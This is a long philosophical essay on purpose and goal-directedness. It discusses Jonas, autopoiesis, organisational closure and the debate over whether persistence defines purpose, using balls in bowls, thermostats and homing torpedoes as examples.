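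This argument is incomplete because the pilot also consists of parts. She wants to hit the ship, although none of her brain cells does. Jonas therefore had to explain what a whole pilot has that a whole torpedo lacks, and he answered that the pilot has needs.

Animals act because they need things. Jonas complained that cybernetics described an animal as perception and movement, and left out the emotion that connects the two. A hungry fox chases a hare, while a well-fed fox with the same eyes and legs may let it go by. A cybernetician could give a machine a hunger signal that switches the chase on and off, much as Tolman's determining adjustment did for the kitten. Jonas could reply that the signal reflects a real need in the fox but not in the machine, which would be no worse off if it never caught anything.

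### Why metabolism matters

Jonas traced need to metabolism. Food becomes part of an animal and replaces material that the animal keeps losing, whereas petrol passes through a car's engine and leaves the engine much as it was. An organism is free of any particular matter because it can exchange its matter and remain the same organism, but it has to keep getting more. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom".

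A machine exists whether or not it is running, so a thermostat switched off for a week is still the same thermostat. An organism exists only as long as it keeps replacing what breaks down, and it can fail to. If a cell stops making a protein that breaks down by half every day, less than 1 per cent of the protein is left after a week. Jonas concluded that an organism has a concern for its own existence, and that this is why anything else can matter to it.

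Chemistry alone does not establish that conclusion. A candle flame also lasts only while it draws in wax and air, yet few people think that burning matters to the flame. Jonas supported the conclusion by appealing to experience. He imagined an observer who knew all the laws of physics and nothing else. This observer would see particles gather and disperse, but would have no reason to pick out one cluster as an individual with a life to lose. Jonas argued that we can pick it out because we are living bodies ourselves, and "life can only be known by life".

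This may explain why we attribute needs to a lion. It is weaker support for attributing them to a starfish or a maple tree, because we experience our own needs but infer theirs only by analogy. McDougall had admitted the same about animal striving. Sachs agrees with Jonas that cybernetics failed to explain biological purpose, but he advises enactivists, who hold that mind arises from the activity by which living things maintain themselves, not to base their science on this appeal to experience.

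### From "as if" to self-production

In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) tried to combine Jonas's philosophy with a theory of the cell. They started from Immanuel Kant, who held that we cannot understand organisms without thinking of them as natural purposes. Kant took this to be a fact about human judgement, and did not think we could know whether the purposes were really there. According to Weber and Varela, most modern biologists speak only as if organisms had purposes. They say what a wing is for, but regard its apparent purpose as a result of natural selection and think a factual description could replace such talk.

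Weber and Varela wanted to show that an organism's purposes are real and its own. They used the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, which Varela had developed with the biologist Humberto Maturana in the early 1970s. In a cell, a network of reactions makes the molecules that carry out the reactions. Some of these molecules form a membrane, which keeps the others close enough together to go on reacting. The cell thus produces itself, including the boundary that separates it from its surroundings.

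Weber and Varela argued that a cell, by producing itself, becomes an individual distinct from its environment. Because it has to keep itself going, things around it can help or harm it. Sugar, for example, is just a molecule until there is a bacterium that can live on it. They concluded that an organism is a subject, and that its purposes depend on what proves valuable to it as it keeps itself alive.

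The weak point is the inference that what helps the cell continue is good for it. We can say that rain keeps a river flowing without supposing that rain is good for the river. Maturana and Varela themselves once treated purpose as part of an observer's description, not of the living system. *Living systems* presses this point by comparing autopoietic theory with enactivism. Both start from the observation that living systems and their environments continually affect each other, but only enactivists draw teleological conclusions from it. *Living systems* argues that the observation alone does not justify those conclusions.

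### Precariousness and adaptivity

Later enactivists tried to say more precisely what self-production must include. *From autopoiesis to self-optimization* (Froese, Weber and colleagues, 2023) names precariousness and adaptivity among the concepts that make explicit what was implicit in the original theory.

A network is precarious if its processes would run down without the support of the others. A small change to von Bertalanffy's open system, which a steady inflow supplies from outside, shows the difference this makes. Suppose instead that two substances, x and y, make each other:

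dx/dt = ay − kx

dy/dt = ax − ky

Here a is the rate at which each substance produces the other, and k is the rate at which each breaks down. Adding the equations shows that the total amount changes at the rate (a − k)(x + y). If a is greater than k, the total grows, and in a real cell it would grow until food ran short. If a is less than k, both substances disappear. If a poison stops x from making y, y declines, and then x does too.

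Von Bertalanffy's vessel refills after someone empties it, because its supply comes from outside. The self-producing pair of chemicals cannot recover from zero, since nothing is left to make either one, so in that respect the pair is less persistent than the vessel. For a follower of Jonas, this is why the pair has something at stake, although two chemicals in a dish are still much simpler than a cell.

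Di Paolo, whose light-seeking robots the previous section described, argued in 2005 that precarious self-production was not enough. Autopoiesis is all or nothing, because a cell either produces itself or does not. A bacterium might drift in a sugar solution and live until the sugar ran out. It would be robust, but it would behave the same whether sugar was plentiful or running low. Di Paolo thought conditions could be better or worse for the bacterium only if it could tell whether its state was moving toward the limit of what it could survive, and act to reverse that movement. He called this capacity adaptivity.

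Ashby had anticipated part of this idea when he placed the critical states of an animal's step-functions inside the lethal limits. But an ultrastable system does not have to react until it reaches a critical state, whereas Di Paolo's bacterium responds to the direction it is heading. The limits must also come from the system's self-production. The robots did not meet that condition, because Di Paolo had set the bounds on their neural activity and nothing in the robots would have decayed if the activity had exceeded them.

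These refinements make the theory more exact, but not yet easy to test. Froese and colleagues, who support the theory, concede that autopoiesis has not connected productively with mainstream biology, mainly because specific working hypotheses have been hard to derive from it.

### The quarrel over Ashby's legacy

In *Life After Ashby*, Froese and Stewart (2010) argued that self-production, as Maturana and Varela first conceived it, is necessary for life but not enough to distinguish living things from nonliving ones. They listed constructive, interactive, normative and historical requirements that it fails to meet, and added requirements drawn from lived experience.

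Froese and Stewart also traced the assumptions of autopoietic theory to Ashby. Ashby had written that the material of a system is irrelevant to cybernetics, and they read autopoietic theory as taking over this attitude. *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, a reply by Bich and Arnellos (2012), describes this as one of the main points at issue. It would be a serious fault for anyone who follows Jonas, because if material does not matter, a computer model of a cell could have the same organisation as the cell, although no molecule in the model ever wears out.

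Bich and Arnellos reject this reading. They find only a few references to Ashby in the early work on autopoiesis, and point out that when Maturana mentioned ultrastability in 1970, he was describing the nervous system, not the organism as a whole. They think the two theories are about different kinds of change. Ashby described components that stay the same while their states change, as when the homeostat's magnets turn, whereas autopoietic theory is about components that the system itself makes, transforms and replaces.

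To find closer relatives of autopoiesis, Bich and Arnellos turn to the embryologist Paul Weiss, who distinguished a cell's maintenance from its operation. Weiss also proposed a numerical mark of a system, that the whole varies much less than its parts do:

V(S) << V(A) + V(B) + V(C) + …

where V(S) is the variance of the whole and the other terms are the variances of its constituents. Suppose that a whole is the sum of two quantities that each have a variance of 4. If they vary independently, their sum has a variance of 8. If the sum has a variance of only 0.5, changes in one must largely offset changes in the other. This is a good measure of compensation, but a house with a thermostat has it too, since the heat lost and the heat supplied can both vary widely while the balance between them hardly changes. Weiss's inequality therefore does not separate organisms from feedback machines. Only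 the further point about maintenance does that, because the furnace never rebuilds the thermostat.

The two sides largely agree about Ashby himself. Bich and Arnellos also agree with Froese and Stewart that autopoietic theory lacks an adequate account of adaptive interaction, thermodynamics and the instability of living things, but they disagree about whether this fault came from Ashby.

### Organisational closure

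Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio, Leonardo Bich and others developed the organisational approach, an attempt to define the required kind of self-maintenance without appealing to experience. Gambarotto and Mossio (2022) treat autopoietic enactivism as one branch of the same theory of biological autonomy.

Its central concept is the constraint, a structure that channels a process without being used up by it. An enzyme speeds up a reaction and comes out unchanged, and a blood vessel directs the flow of blood without being used up. Over longer periods, enzymes and vessels do wear out, and other processes have to rebuild them. A set of constraints has closure if each one depends on at least one other in the set for its upkeep and helps to maintain at least one other. For example, a cell's membrane keeps its enzymes together, and some of those enzymes make material for the membrane.

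Some loops lack this kind of closure. In the water cycle, rain feeds rivers, rivers flow to the sea, and seawater evaporates to form clouds, but the cycle does not produce the hills that channel the rivers. A torpedo also lacks closure, because its steering gear constrains the rudder's movement but nothing aboard produces steering gear.

In 2017, Mossio and Bich argued that closure makes an organism teleological because its activity contributes to the conditions on which its existence depends. Perry had asked for a way in which the result of an act helps explain the act, and closure provides one. A heart is beating today partly because its earlier beats carried oxygen to the heart muscle and to the organs that sustain it. The effects of past beats are among the causes of present ones, so the explanation doesn't require a later event to cause an earlier one.

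Sachs thinks that the organisational approach succeeds where cybernetics failed. An organism's organisation is closed, because its constraints maintain one another, but the organism is open to the flow of matter and energy. Together, these amount to Jonas's needful freedom, and Sachs concludes that Jonas was wrong to think that no form of circular causation could explain it. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* similarly credits the organisational approach with placing mechanism and purpose, which Kant had found to be in conflict, in a single causal network.

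A sceptic can accept this account of how organisms persist and still ask why we should call it purpose. Proponents of the organisational approach can answer that closure supplies a standard of success and failure. A heart that stops pumping has failed because the rest of the body depends on its pumping, whatever an observer thinks. However, this standard for judging organs does not yet explain why a person acts, for example by crossing a room to get a drink.

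### Goals nested within self-maintenance

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, took up that problem in 2025. They began with habits, which partly maintain themselves because acting on a habit strengthens the pathways that make it easier to repeat. A single habit is more like a parasite than a subject. But when many habits depend on one another, they form a behavioural identity that the agent can maintain or lose. The agent's most general goal is to maintain this whole organisation of behaviour, which the body supports but which is distinct from metabolism.

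More specific goals are means to the general one. Barandiaran and Rama give the example of a man at a party who wants ginger ale in a particular tall glass, a drink that for him means comfort and company. He needs both the ginger ale and the glass. There is no ginger ale in the refrigerator or the pantry, and the nearby shop has none of his preferred brand, so he goes to a café. If every way of achieving a goal fails, he can drop it and look for another way to achieve the larger goal it served. He might settle for iced tea, for example, if he mostly wanted to feel at ease.

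They set out requirements for purposeful behaviour from beginning to end:

- It must begin in relation to the goal. Someone who comes across a 50-euro note was not walking down the street in order to find it, although bending down to pick it up is directed at the note.
- While it is under way, the agent must be able to compensate for disturbances, or change its strategy when something blocks the way.
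- How it ends must make a difference to what the agent does next. After success, the agent moves on to something else. After failure, it adjusts, tries another means or gives up in favour of a goal that fits with its others.

The middle requirement covers most of what other authors call persistence and plasticity. Barandiaran and Rama think the last requirement is the most revealing, because when a machine misses its designer's target, the failure typically has no consequences for the machine.

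Barandiaran and Rama apply the scheme to a mistake that the psychologist Jean Piaget studied in infants of about 8 to 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy at place A at least three times, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it at place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant often reaches for A again. Barandiaran and Rama argue that the infant's goal is the toy and that the habit of going to A has interfered, though an observer who looked only at the reach might think A was the goal. They cite findings that infants correct their reach if the target moves, and look at the people around them more after a wrong search. Direct evidence of what infants do right after the failure would be stronger, but they found surprisingly little published on this, apart from experimenters' reports that some infants go straight on to B.

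The requirements alone do not exclude machines. A programmer could give a delivery robot a tree of goals, with instructions to try another route if one fails and to abandon a parcel if every route fails. The robot would then adjust, switch means and move on coherently. Barandiaran and Rama would still call its goals external, because it has no precarious identity that failure could damage. Whether a system has purposes of its own therefore depends on the older idea of self-maintenance, and their detailed account of behaviour describes how those purposes work.

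### Whether Ashby had already answered

A defender of Ashby can point out that he already connected goals to survival through the essential variables, and argue that Jonas's successors have put his point in different words.

The reply works better for Ashby's account of animals than for the homeostat, which is not harmed when it goes outside its limits. His theory applies equally to both, so it cannot by itself explain why limits matter to an animal but not to the homeostat. Closure offers an explanation, because an animal's blood pressure, for example, keeps blood flowing to the organs that maintain that pressure.

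*For Biological Systems, Maintaining Essential Variables Within Viability Limits Is Not Passive* takes a middle position. It responds to an article by Stefano Franchi, who thought that Ashby's work led to a picture of living things as passive, "sleeping" machines, in conflict with Jonas and Varela. The reply argues that a living system must be active to keep its essential variables within limits. It also argues that Ashby was investigating adaptivity rather than autonomy, so his work neither supports nor contradicts the later theories. That seems right about the homeostat, which modelled how an animal finds new behaviour and did not need to build itself for that.

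### Ends that do not serve survival

A purpose can be a person's own without promoting biological survival. Archimedes had a purpose in drawing his diagram, although it did not help sustain his metabolism, and hunger strikers have one even though they deliberately damage their metabolism.

The difficulty also worried enactivists. McGann (2007), in *Enactive theorists do it on purpose*, complained that the enactive literature treated autopoiesis as the foundation of teleology but offered no account of goals that covered social and cultural activities as well as biological maintenance. Jonas's position can partly accommodate such activities, because it can require a purpose to belong to a being that has needs without requiring the purpose to serve them. Barandiaran and Rama go further and change what the agent maintains, so that Archimedes might have been preserving his life as a mathematician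 even as he endangered his body.

This saves the examples, but the requirement then excludes very little, because almost any end that a person holds to could count as part of her identity. The requirement is also hard to apply to people who want to become different. Someone who gives up drinking is trying to destroy a habit, and one can say that she does so for the sake of her family or her work. Someone who wants to leave her whole former life behind is a harder case, since she is trying to end the organisation that her purposes are supposed to maintain.

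### A machine that maintains itself

If purpose requires self-maintenance, an engineer might try to build a machine that maintains itself. A robot that had to find fuel and replace its corroding parts, making the new ones from scrap with tools it also had to replace, would have much more at stake than a torpedo does.

Bich and Arnellos argue that self-production is possible only where components transform and replace one another as molecules do. A robot that changed its own batteries would fall far short of this condition, though the condition does not require carbon or natural birth. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, judge it unlikely that machines could develop even minimal agency of their own. They argue that organisms continually counteract entropy, which involves making their own chemical components and reproducing, whereas any agency a machine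 appears to have reflects that of the people who made it.

"Unlikely" is a prediction about what engineers will achieve, and a successful machine would refute it. Anyone who accepts closure as sufficient would then have to grant the machine purposes of its own, even though people designed it. The difference from cybernetics would also be smaller than it first appears. Barandiaran and Rama ground purposes in a system's present organisation and reject accounts that ground them in evolutionary history, so for them too, a system's origin does not settle whether its purposes are real. They differ from Ashby over what the present organisation has to do.

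### The 2025 critique of biological agency

Other critics doubt that biology needs inherent purposes. In *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025), DiFrisco and Gawne examined the claim that every organism, with or without a nervous system, is capable of goal-directed and self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They found the claim theoretically unsound and saw no evidence that it could advance experimental research. In their view, complex feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection explain the same facts better.

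They allow two kinds of goal-directedness. One is adaptation, which selection explains. The other depends on mental representations of goals, which may exist in only a few animal lineages. They see nothing else common to yeast, ferns and mammals for a further concept of agency to explain.

One of their examples is a problem for the view that self-maintenance is the highest goal. Males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, mate so frantically in the breeding season that they develop anaemia, liver damage and bleeding in the gut, and die soon afterwards. They live longer if experimenters keep them away from females. The behaviour helps a male leave offspring but not survive. Ashby had set aside behaviour that preserves the species for a similar reason. Barandiaran and Rama could say that a male *Antechinus* maintains an organisation of behaviour that includes mating, but then evolution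 seems to explain why that organisation includes behaviour that kills him.

The critique applies less to some versions of intrinsic grounding than to others. The organisational approach offers a mechanism, so it avoids the charge of putting purpose beyond mechanisms, but it is more exposed to the demand for results. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda compares the organisational account with a "dynamical" rival and likewise proposes that an acceptable account of agency must show that agency is indispensable to explanation. If a biologist already knows which enzymes build a membrane and how the membrane keeps them together, a defender of the account has to show what she would miss by not calling this a purpose.

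In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball agrees that claims as bold as those DiFrisco and Gawne attack would need strong proof, but says that the pair "have tilted at a broad target". The dispute continued in July 2026, when Quanta Magazine reported DiFrisco's view that agency is a psychological concept, traditionally applied to human behaviour, and that extending it to all of biology risks attributing a hidden self-awareness to every living thing. Jonas would have accepted some of that risk, since he thought we recognise life by what we know of it from within.

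### Whether a stake adds tenacity

None of these arguments for intrinsic grounding includes the claim that a system pursues its own purposes more persistently than those someone else gave it. Jonas asked whose purpose the torpedo was carrying out, and his answer did not depend on how persistently it followed the ship. The arguments from self-production and closure are likewise about whether a purpose is genuine.

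Barandiaran and Rama, who discuss persistence directly, treat repeated effort after failure as ambiguous, and they don't make the claim either. A man who knocks on a door several times is trying to get an answer. A broken washing machine that keeps repeating the same programme isn't trying to do anything, and they suggest the same is true of a shocked soldier who keeps pulling the trigger of an empty machine gun. They also think giving up can be purposeful if the agent turns to something else that serves its larger goals.

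Jonas holds that an organism must keep going, and this need can give it a reason either to try harder or to stop. A hungry fox has a reason to chase a hare, but the chase uses up energy that the fox needs to stay alive. A torpedo has no such reason to stop, and can follow the ship until its fuel runs out.

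## Whether persistence admits too much: pendulums and balls in bowls

A torpedo needs a sensor and a rudder to persist, but a ball in a bowl persists with neither. From any point below the rim, it rolls down, swings back and forth and comes to rest at the bottom. If someone pushes it up any side, it returns unless the push carries it over the rim, which takes about 0.005 joules for a 10-gram ball in a bowl 5 centimetres deep.

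A ball in a bowl shows plasticity, because it reaches the bottom from many starting points, and persistence, because it still gets there when pushed off course. If plasticity and persistence are enough for purpose, the ball has the purpose of reaching the bottom. Hardly anyone believes this, so the ball is a counterexample to the definition.

Persistence may admit too much as a definition of purpose, a difficulty Bedau calls the equilibrium problem in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. A pendulum slowed by the air would meet the definition, since it returns to hanging straight down after every gust of wind. Nagel himself conceded that persistence and plasticity occur in "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored". The problem also affects the view that persistence is only evidence of purpose, because the evidence is weak if nearly everything that settles also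 persists.

Most people would want a definition of purpose to exclude a ball in a bowl, a pendulum and a river running to the sea, but to include a thermostat and a homing torpedo. Philosophers and biologists have tried to separate the two groups in several ways, and some have decided not to separate them.

### Energy of its own

A thermostat's furnace burns fuel, whereas the ball returns using energy from the hand that pushed it. Perry required a reserve of energy, and Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow limited purpose to active behaviour. Requiring a system to have its own source of energy excludes the ball and the pendulum but includes the torpedo, and also the thermostat if we count the furnace as part of the system.

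The river is harder to exclude. If a landslide blocks the valley, the water rises until it spills over the lowest point and runs on toward the sea. The energy for this comes from the sun, not the landslide. The sun evaporated the water that later fell as rain in the hills, and the river stored that energy in the height of its water upstream. Rosenblueth and his colleagues allowed an object to use energy it had stored earlier, so the river seems to qualify.

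A table-tennis ball can float in the upward stream of a hair dryer. If someone nudges it sideways, the moving air pushes it back, with energy from the dryer's motor. Few people who deny that the ball in the bowl has a goal would say that this one does, so the energy requirement admits too much. It also excludes too much, because it rules out a vulture that soars toward a carcass and corrects its course all the way.

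### Braithwaite and the range of circumstances

The Cambridge philosopher R. B. Braithwaite made plasticity central to his account of goals in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). Tugby counts him among the pioneers of the attempt to base goals on patterns of behaviour alone. Braithwaite considered the various circumstances, or field conditions, that a system might meet and the chain of causes that would follow in each. He called the set of circumstances in which the chain would end in the goal its variancy. If e is the system's present state, f a set of circumstances and Γ the goal, the variancy is

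V = {f : e together with f leads to Γ}

and the behaviour is plastic if V has more than one member.

A torpedo's variancy includes the ship's turning left, turning right or slowing down. Similarly, the ball's variancy includes every push too weak to lift it over the rim, and the pendulum's includes every moderate gust. The river can also get past an obstacle by another route, which James's iron filings could not do. The plasticity criterion therefore admits all five cases.

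Braithwaite could have required the routes to differ in kind. Romeo can climb a wall, walk round it or find a door, while the ball can only roll. But an ordinary thermostat can only turn the furnace on and off, so this requirement would exclude it too.

He did think that teleological explanations are valuable mainly when we know the variancy from experience and cannot deduce it from causal laws. We can deduce the ball's variancy from elementary physics, which may be why nobody explains its motion by a goal. But this standard concerns which explanations are useful to us. By it, the same torpedo's goal would help a sailor explain its course but add little for the engineer who designed it.

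### Nagel's compensating parts

Nagel tried to identify what the ball lacks. He presented his system-property view in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and revised it in lectures at Columbia University in 1977. Suppose, for example, that a state G of a whole system depends on two variables, A and B, and that a change in A alone would take the system out of G. On his view, the system is organised toward G if, within some range, such a change in A causes a change in B that keeps the system in G or returns it there.

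One of his examples was the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. When the animal drinks or sweats, both rates change, and together these changes bring the proportion back toward 90 per cent.

This account still admits the ball. Let A be the ball's distance from the centre of the bowl and B the pull of gravity along the slope. When A increases, so does B, and the ball returns. Nagel therefore added orthogonality, the requirement that, within limits, any value of one variable is compatible with any value of the other at the same moment.

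The table applies this to a room and a ball in a bowl. The room should stay at 20°C, and it loses 0.2 kilowatts of heat for each degree it is warmer than the air outside. Its furnace can supply up to 8 kilowatts. The ball weighs 10 grams, and the inside of the bowl is part of a sphere with a radius of 10 centimetres.

| System | Disturbance | Compensation | What else the compensation could have been at that moment |
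|---|---|---|---|
| Room, 10°C outside | loses 2 kW | furnace supplies 2 kW | anything from 0 to 8 kW |
| Room, 0°C outside | loses 4 kW | furnace supplies 4 kW | anything from 0 to 8 kW |
| Room, −10°C outside | loses 6 kW | furnace supplies 6 kW | anything from 0 to 8 kW |
| Ball | 1 cm from the centre | pull of 0.01 newtons | nothing else |
| Ball | 2 cm from the centre | pull of 0.02 newtons | nothing else |
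| Ball | 3 cm from the centre | pull of 0.03 newtons | nothing else |

If someone disconnects the thermostat, the furnace may go on supplying 2 kilowatts while the room loses 6. A mismatch can occur even when everything works, because an open door lets heat out before the furnace responds. But the ball's position and the shape of the bowl fix the pull toward the centre immediately, so a ball 2 centimetres from the centre never has the pull it would have at 1 centimetre.

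Orthogonality also excludes the pendulum, because the bob's position determines the pull on it, and the river, because the shape of the land determines which way it flows. It admits the torpedo, because the rudder can point the wrong way. Nagel's own example was Watt's governor. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, its arms can spread to any width at any engine speed, because no known law of nature links the two.

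### Rubber bands, magnets and a broken bowl

Nagel's condition classifies the five cases well, but he didn't specify clearly which variables must be independent. Bedau tries several readings and finds a counterexample to each.

Requiring that at least two independent variables govern the system would not exclude pendulums. We could hang the bob from a rubber band whose length changes with temperature, or hang the whole pendulum from a balloon, so that gravity weakens slightly as the balloon rises. Either pendulum would meet the requirement, but it would have no more of a goal than before. Most real pendulums would meet it too, because air resistance, for example, varies independently of gravity.

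Perhaps a system has a purpose only if at least two independent forces restore it, as the kidneys and muscles do for the blood. A pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it meets this condition, since gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated would exclude the pendulum, but it would also exclude the kidneys and muscles, which each respond to the blood and not directly to each other.

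The remaining possibility, shown in the table, is that whatever restores the system must be independent of whatever disturbs it. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield pointed out in 1976 that the two are not independent in a working thermostat, which makes the furnace's output follow the loss of heat. Nagel replied that the variables must be independent apart from the balance that the system itself brings about, which is why he imagined the governor disconnected from the engine. Bedau does the same to the ball by shattering the bowl. The ball's distance from the centre then no longer produces a pull toward it, so the balance depended on the structure of this system too.

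The two cases are not quite alike, because a disconnected governor still has arms and the engine still has a speed, so the two can vary separately. When the bowl is in pieces, there is no pull toward the centre to vary. A bowl of soft clay is a better example. By reshaping the clay, we can give the slope 2 centimetres from the centre almost any steepness, and so almost any pull. The law of gravity fixes the pull only for a given shape, just as the laws of electricity fix the furnace's output only for given wiring. Nagel needs a reason to treat the wiring, but not the shape, as something that could have been different.

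Nagel relied on a distinction between laws of nature and regularities that hold only in special structures. McShea sees no principled way to draw it, since a governor obeys natural laws and so did the factory that made it. Nagel also meant only the known laws. Suppes (2012) reports in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* that Nagel was willing to accept this dependence on current knowledge. Nagel had already observed in 1961 that people once thought falling bodies and rising smoke were goal-directed, and changed their minds as physics improved. He left open whether the distinction always has an objective basis. If it does not, a system could lose its goal because of a discovery in physics, even though nothing in the system had changed.

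Nagel's idea may be better expressed in terms of how the disturbance is connected to the correction. A sensor and a wire connect the room's temperature to the furnace. This connection takes time to act, and it can fail while the room and the furnace stay the same. The philosopher Robert Van Gulick similarly suggested that the causal link between disturbance and correction must not be simple and direct. In reply, Bedau imagines an absurdly complicated pendulum that hangs from a balloon by a rubber band above an electromagnet. The number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the temperature of the pendulum's chamber, and so the length of the band. He concludes that no amount of complexity gives a pendulum a goal.

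The traffic in this example changes the rubber band but does not respond to the bob's motion, so it is not part of the path from the bob's displacement to the force that returns it. A condition on that path could therefore still separate the thermostat from the pendulum. But such a condition would come close to requiring negative feedback, and Sommerhoff had shown that a response can suit its circumstances without negative feedback.

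Such a condition would also admit some natural processes that few people think have goals. Volcanoes release carbon dioxide, which warms the planet. Certain rocks weather faster in a warmer, wetter climate, which removes carbon dioxide from the air and cools the planet again over hundreds of thousands of years. Volcanic release and weathering can be out of balance for a long time, as a furnace's heating and a draughty room's heat loss can be for a few minutes. Nobody designed this cycle, but someone who thinks origins are irrelevant has little reason to say that a thermostat has a goal and the cycle doesn't.

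### Whether the missing ingredient is value

Bedau thinks every condition of this kind will fail because the ball's return to the bottom need not be good for anything. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a governor benefits the people who use the engine. He imagines an animal that keeps its balance with a marble in a bowl-shaped organ. The marble moves as it would in a kitchen bowl, but its return to the bottom now helps the animal, and he says it has become part of a goal-directed system.

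He calls something "good for" a being if it promotes that being's interests, which the being must have regardless of what anyone else thinks of it. Water is good for a plant but not for the whirlpool in a draining bath, even though the whirlpool lasts only as long as water keeps arriving. His view is close to Jonas's, except that he also allows the benefit to go to a user, so the thermostat qualifies because it benefits the householder.

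His example of the organ may instead show that the marble in the organ has what Okasha calls a function, as antlers do, but not necessarily a goal. It is natural to say that the marble is there for balance, but less natural to say that it seeks the bottom of the organ, since a marble that moves the same way in a kitchen bowl does not seek the bottom of the bowl.

The requirement that goal-directed behaviour be of value also fits some torpedoes badly. If a torpedo turns round and homes in on the submarine that fired it, it still corrects its course whenever the submarine turns, but hitting the submarine would not benefit the crew. Bedau allows for such cases in a note, saying it can be enough that an appropriate person believed or intended the behaviour to be of value. But whether the torpedo has a goal then depends partly on that person's beliefs or intentions.

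### Mayr's program

Mayr called a process "teleomatic" if it reaches an end merely by following natural laws, as Babcock and McShea explain in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* (2023). For example, a rock falls until something stops it, and hot iron cools when someone takes it out of the fire. He called a process "teleonomic" if a built-in program controls it, and he included the development of an embryo, the behaviour of animals and the operation of programmed machines.

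According to Okasha, Mayr thought that the essential feature of a goal-directed process is a mechanism that starts it and directs it to an end point. He thought negative feedback often makes the process more precise but is not essential. On this view, a salmon swims toward the stream where it hatched because of a program that existed before it set out. Its persistence is an effect of that program and at most evidence of it.

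The ball, the pendulum and the river have no program in any ordinary sense, while a torpedo's guidance system could contain one. The thermostat is less clear, because its setting exists in advance and determines where the temperature will settle, but hardly amounts to a set of instructions. If a setting counts as a program, the bowl is hard to exclude, since its shape also exists in advance and determines where the ball will settle. Nagel similarly objected that if Mayr consistently excluded automatic processes, he would have to exclude the workings of a clock, which Mayr wanted to include.

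A program may not be sufficient either. When a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's knee, the leg kicks. Nagel accepted that a program controls this reflex but denied that the reflex is goal-directed. Suppes explains that it lacks persistence. So although Nagel doubted that persistence was enough, he used it to judge Mayr's definition.

Mayr also distinguished closed programs, which genes fix completely, from open ones, which learning can modify. Nagel found the distinction hard to apply. Biologists have since become more doubtful about genetic programs in general, and McShea says DNA does not really work like a program.

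The simplest way to exclude the bowl is to say where a program must come from. In the mature version of his account, as Okasha describes it, Mayr required the program to have evolved. One could also allow programs that people write. Either rule excludes an ordinary bowl's shape, although under the second rule the shape might count as a program if a potter chose it so that balls would collect in the middle.

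### Accepting the ball

Ashby's discussion of the pendulum suggests that we could instead accept that the ball is goal-seeking and say that its goal is very simple. Nagel objected that if nearly every process is goal-directed, calling something goal-directed does not distinguish it from anything else. This would be true if goal-directedness were all or nothing. If it comes in degrees, we can still distinguish processes by how goal-directed they are, just as we can distinguish hot things from cold ones even though everything has a temperature.

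Ranking systems only by the size of the push they withstand gives implausible results. Lifting a one-tonne boulder out of a valley 100 metres deep takes about 200 million times as much energy as lifting the ball over the rim of its bowl, so the boulder would rank as more tenacious than any fox. A better scale would also have to include the variety of disturbances and the number of ways a system can respond.

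Bedau raises a different difficulty: a faulty system would be directed to the wrong goal. If a thermostat with a bad sensor holds a room at 27°C when the dial is set to 20°C, it persists toward 27°C. Someone who takes Ashby's view can accept this, and say that the thermostat is bad because it holds the room at 27°C when the householder's goal is 20°C.

Bedau finds it implausible to exclude the ball by adding that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in its end state. On that view, there would have been no goals before there were people, and animals that nobody ever discovers would have none. Also, a marble would not have a goal even if someone cared a great deal about whether it returned to the bottom of a bowl.

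### Direction from a larger field

McShea also accepts that the ball is goal-directed to some degree. According to field theory, which he developed partly with the philosopher Gunnar Babcock, a goal-directed thing moves inside a larger physical structure, called a field, that directs it. The field has to act over a wide area and stay stable for longer than the thing takes to move.

Sea turtles are his main example. Young turtles appear to learn what the Earth's magnetic field is like near the beach where they hatch, and as adults use the field to find the beach again. If a current carries a turtle off course, the field extends there too, so the turtle can correct its path. Similarly, a homing torpedo moves within the sound spreading from a ship, and the ball moves within the Earth's gravity. This also answers the puzzle of future causes, because the turtle is guided by a field that exists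 now, not by its later arrival.

McShea contrasts this with the cybernetic account, in which the torpedo's direction comes from the loop from its sensor to its rudder. The two accounts agree about how a torpedo works, but McShea thinks that focusing on the loop makes it easy to overlook that the sensor would be no help in a silent sea. He also imagines a self-driving car with every turn of the wheel programmed in advance. It could reach its destination without a guiding field, but the slightest error would make it fail.

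Babcock and McShea go further and say that direction always comes from outside. As they point out, nothing in a bacterium contains information about where food is more concentrated, but the bacterium's own machinery determines whether it swims toward a substance or away from it. McShea recognises this when he describes a neon sign beside a restaurant. Drivers head for the restaurant, a moth flies to the sign and a coyote keeps away from both. They respond differently to the same field, so the field alone does not determine the goal.

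The thermostat raises the same problem. The air carries information about the room's current temperature, but only the setting inside the device makes 20°C the target.

We cannot use field theory to settle whether the ball has a purpose, because McShea does not define purpose. He makes only the empirical claim that all the goal-directed things we know are inside guiding fields, so a single odd case does not undermine the theory. But an advertising campaign and a row of markers leading ships into harbour also count as fields, so it is hard to think of an observation that would refute the claim.

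The theory does have a way to put the ball low on the scale. Babcock and McShea argue that seeking a goal requires some freedom from the field, because something that could not stray would not need to seek. This freedom can come from a collision or from a second field, as when wind blows a beach ball up a river against the current. It can also come from inside, as it does in a bacterium, which swims in straight runs separated by tumbles that point it in random directions. The bacterium gets nearer to food by lengthening the runs that happen to go the right way. By contrast, only outside forces, such as pushes and gusts, can move the ball in the bowl off course.

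### A torpedo made by accident

Suppose that Tugby's accidental machine is a torpedo that matches a factory-made one part for part. It has its own fuel, the same sound would guide it, and it would follow a ship through the same range of turns. Its rudder and the ship's direction can also vary independently. So if the factory-made torpedo has a goal by the standards of Braithwaite, Nagel, Ashby or field theory, or by a test that requires a supply of energy, the accidental one does too.

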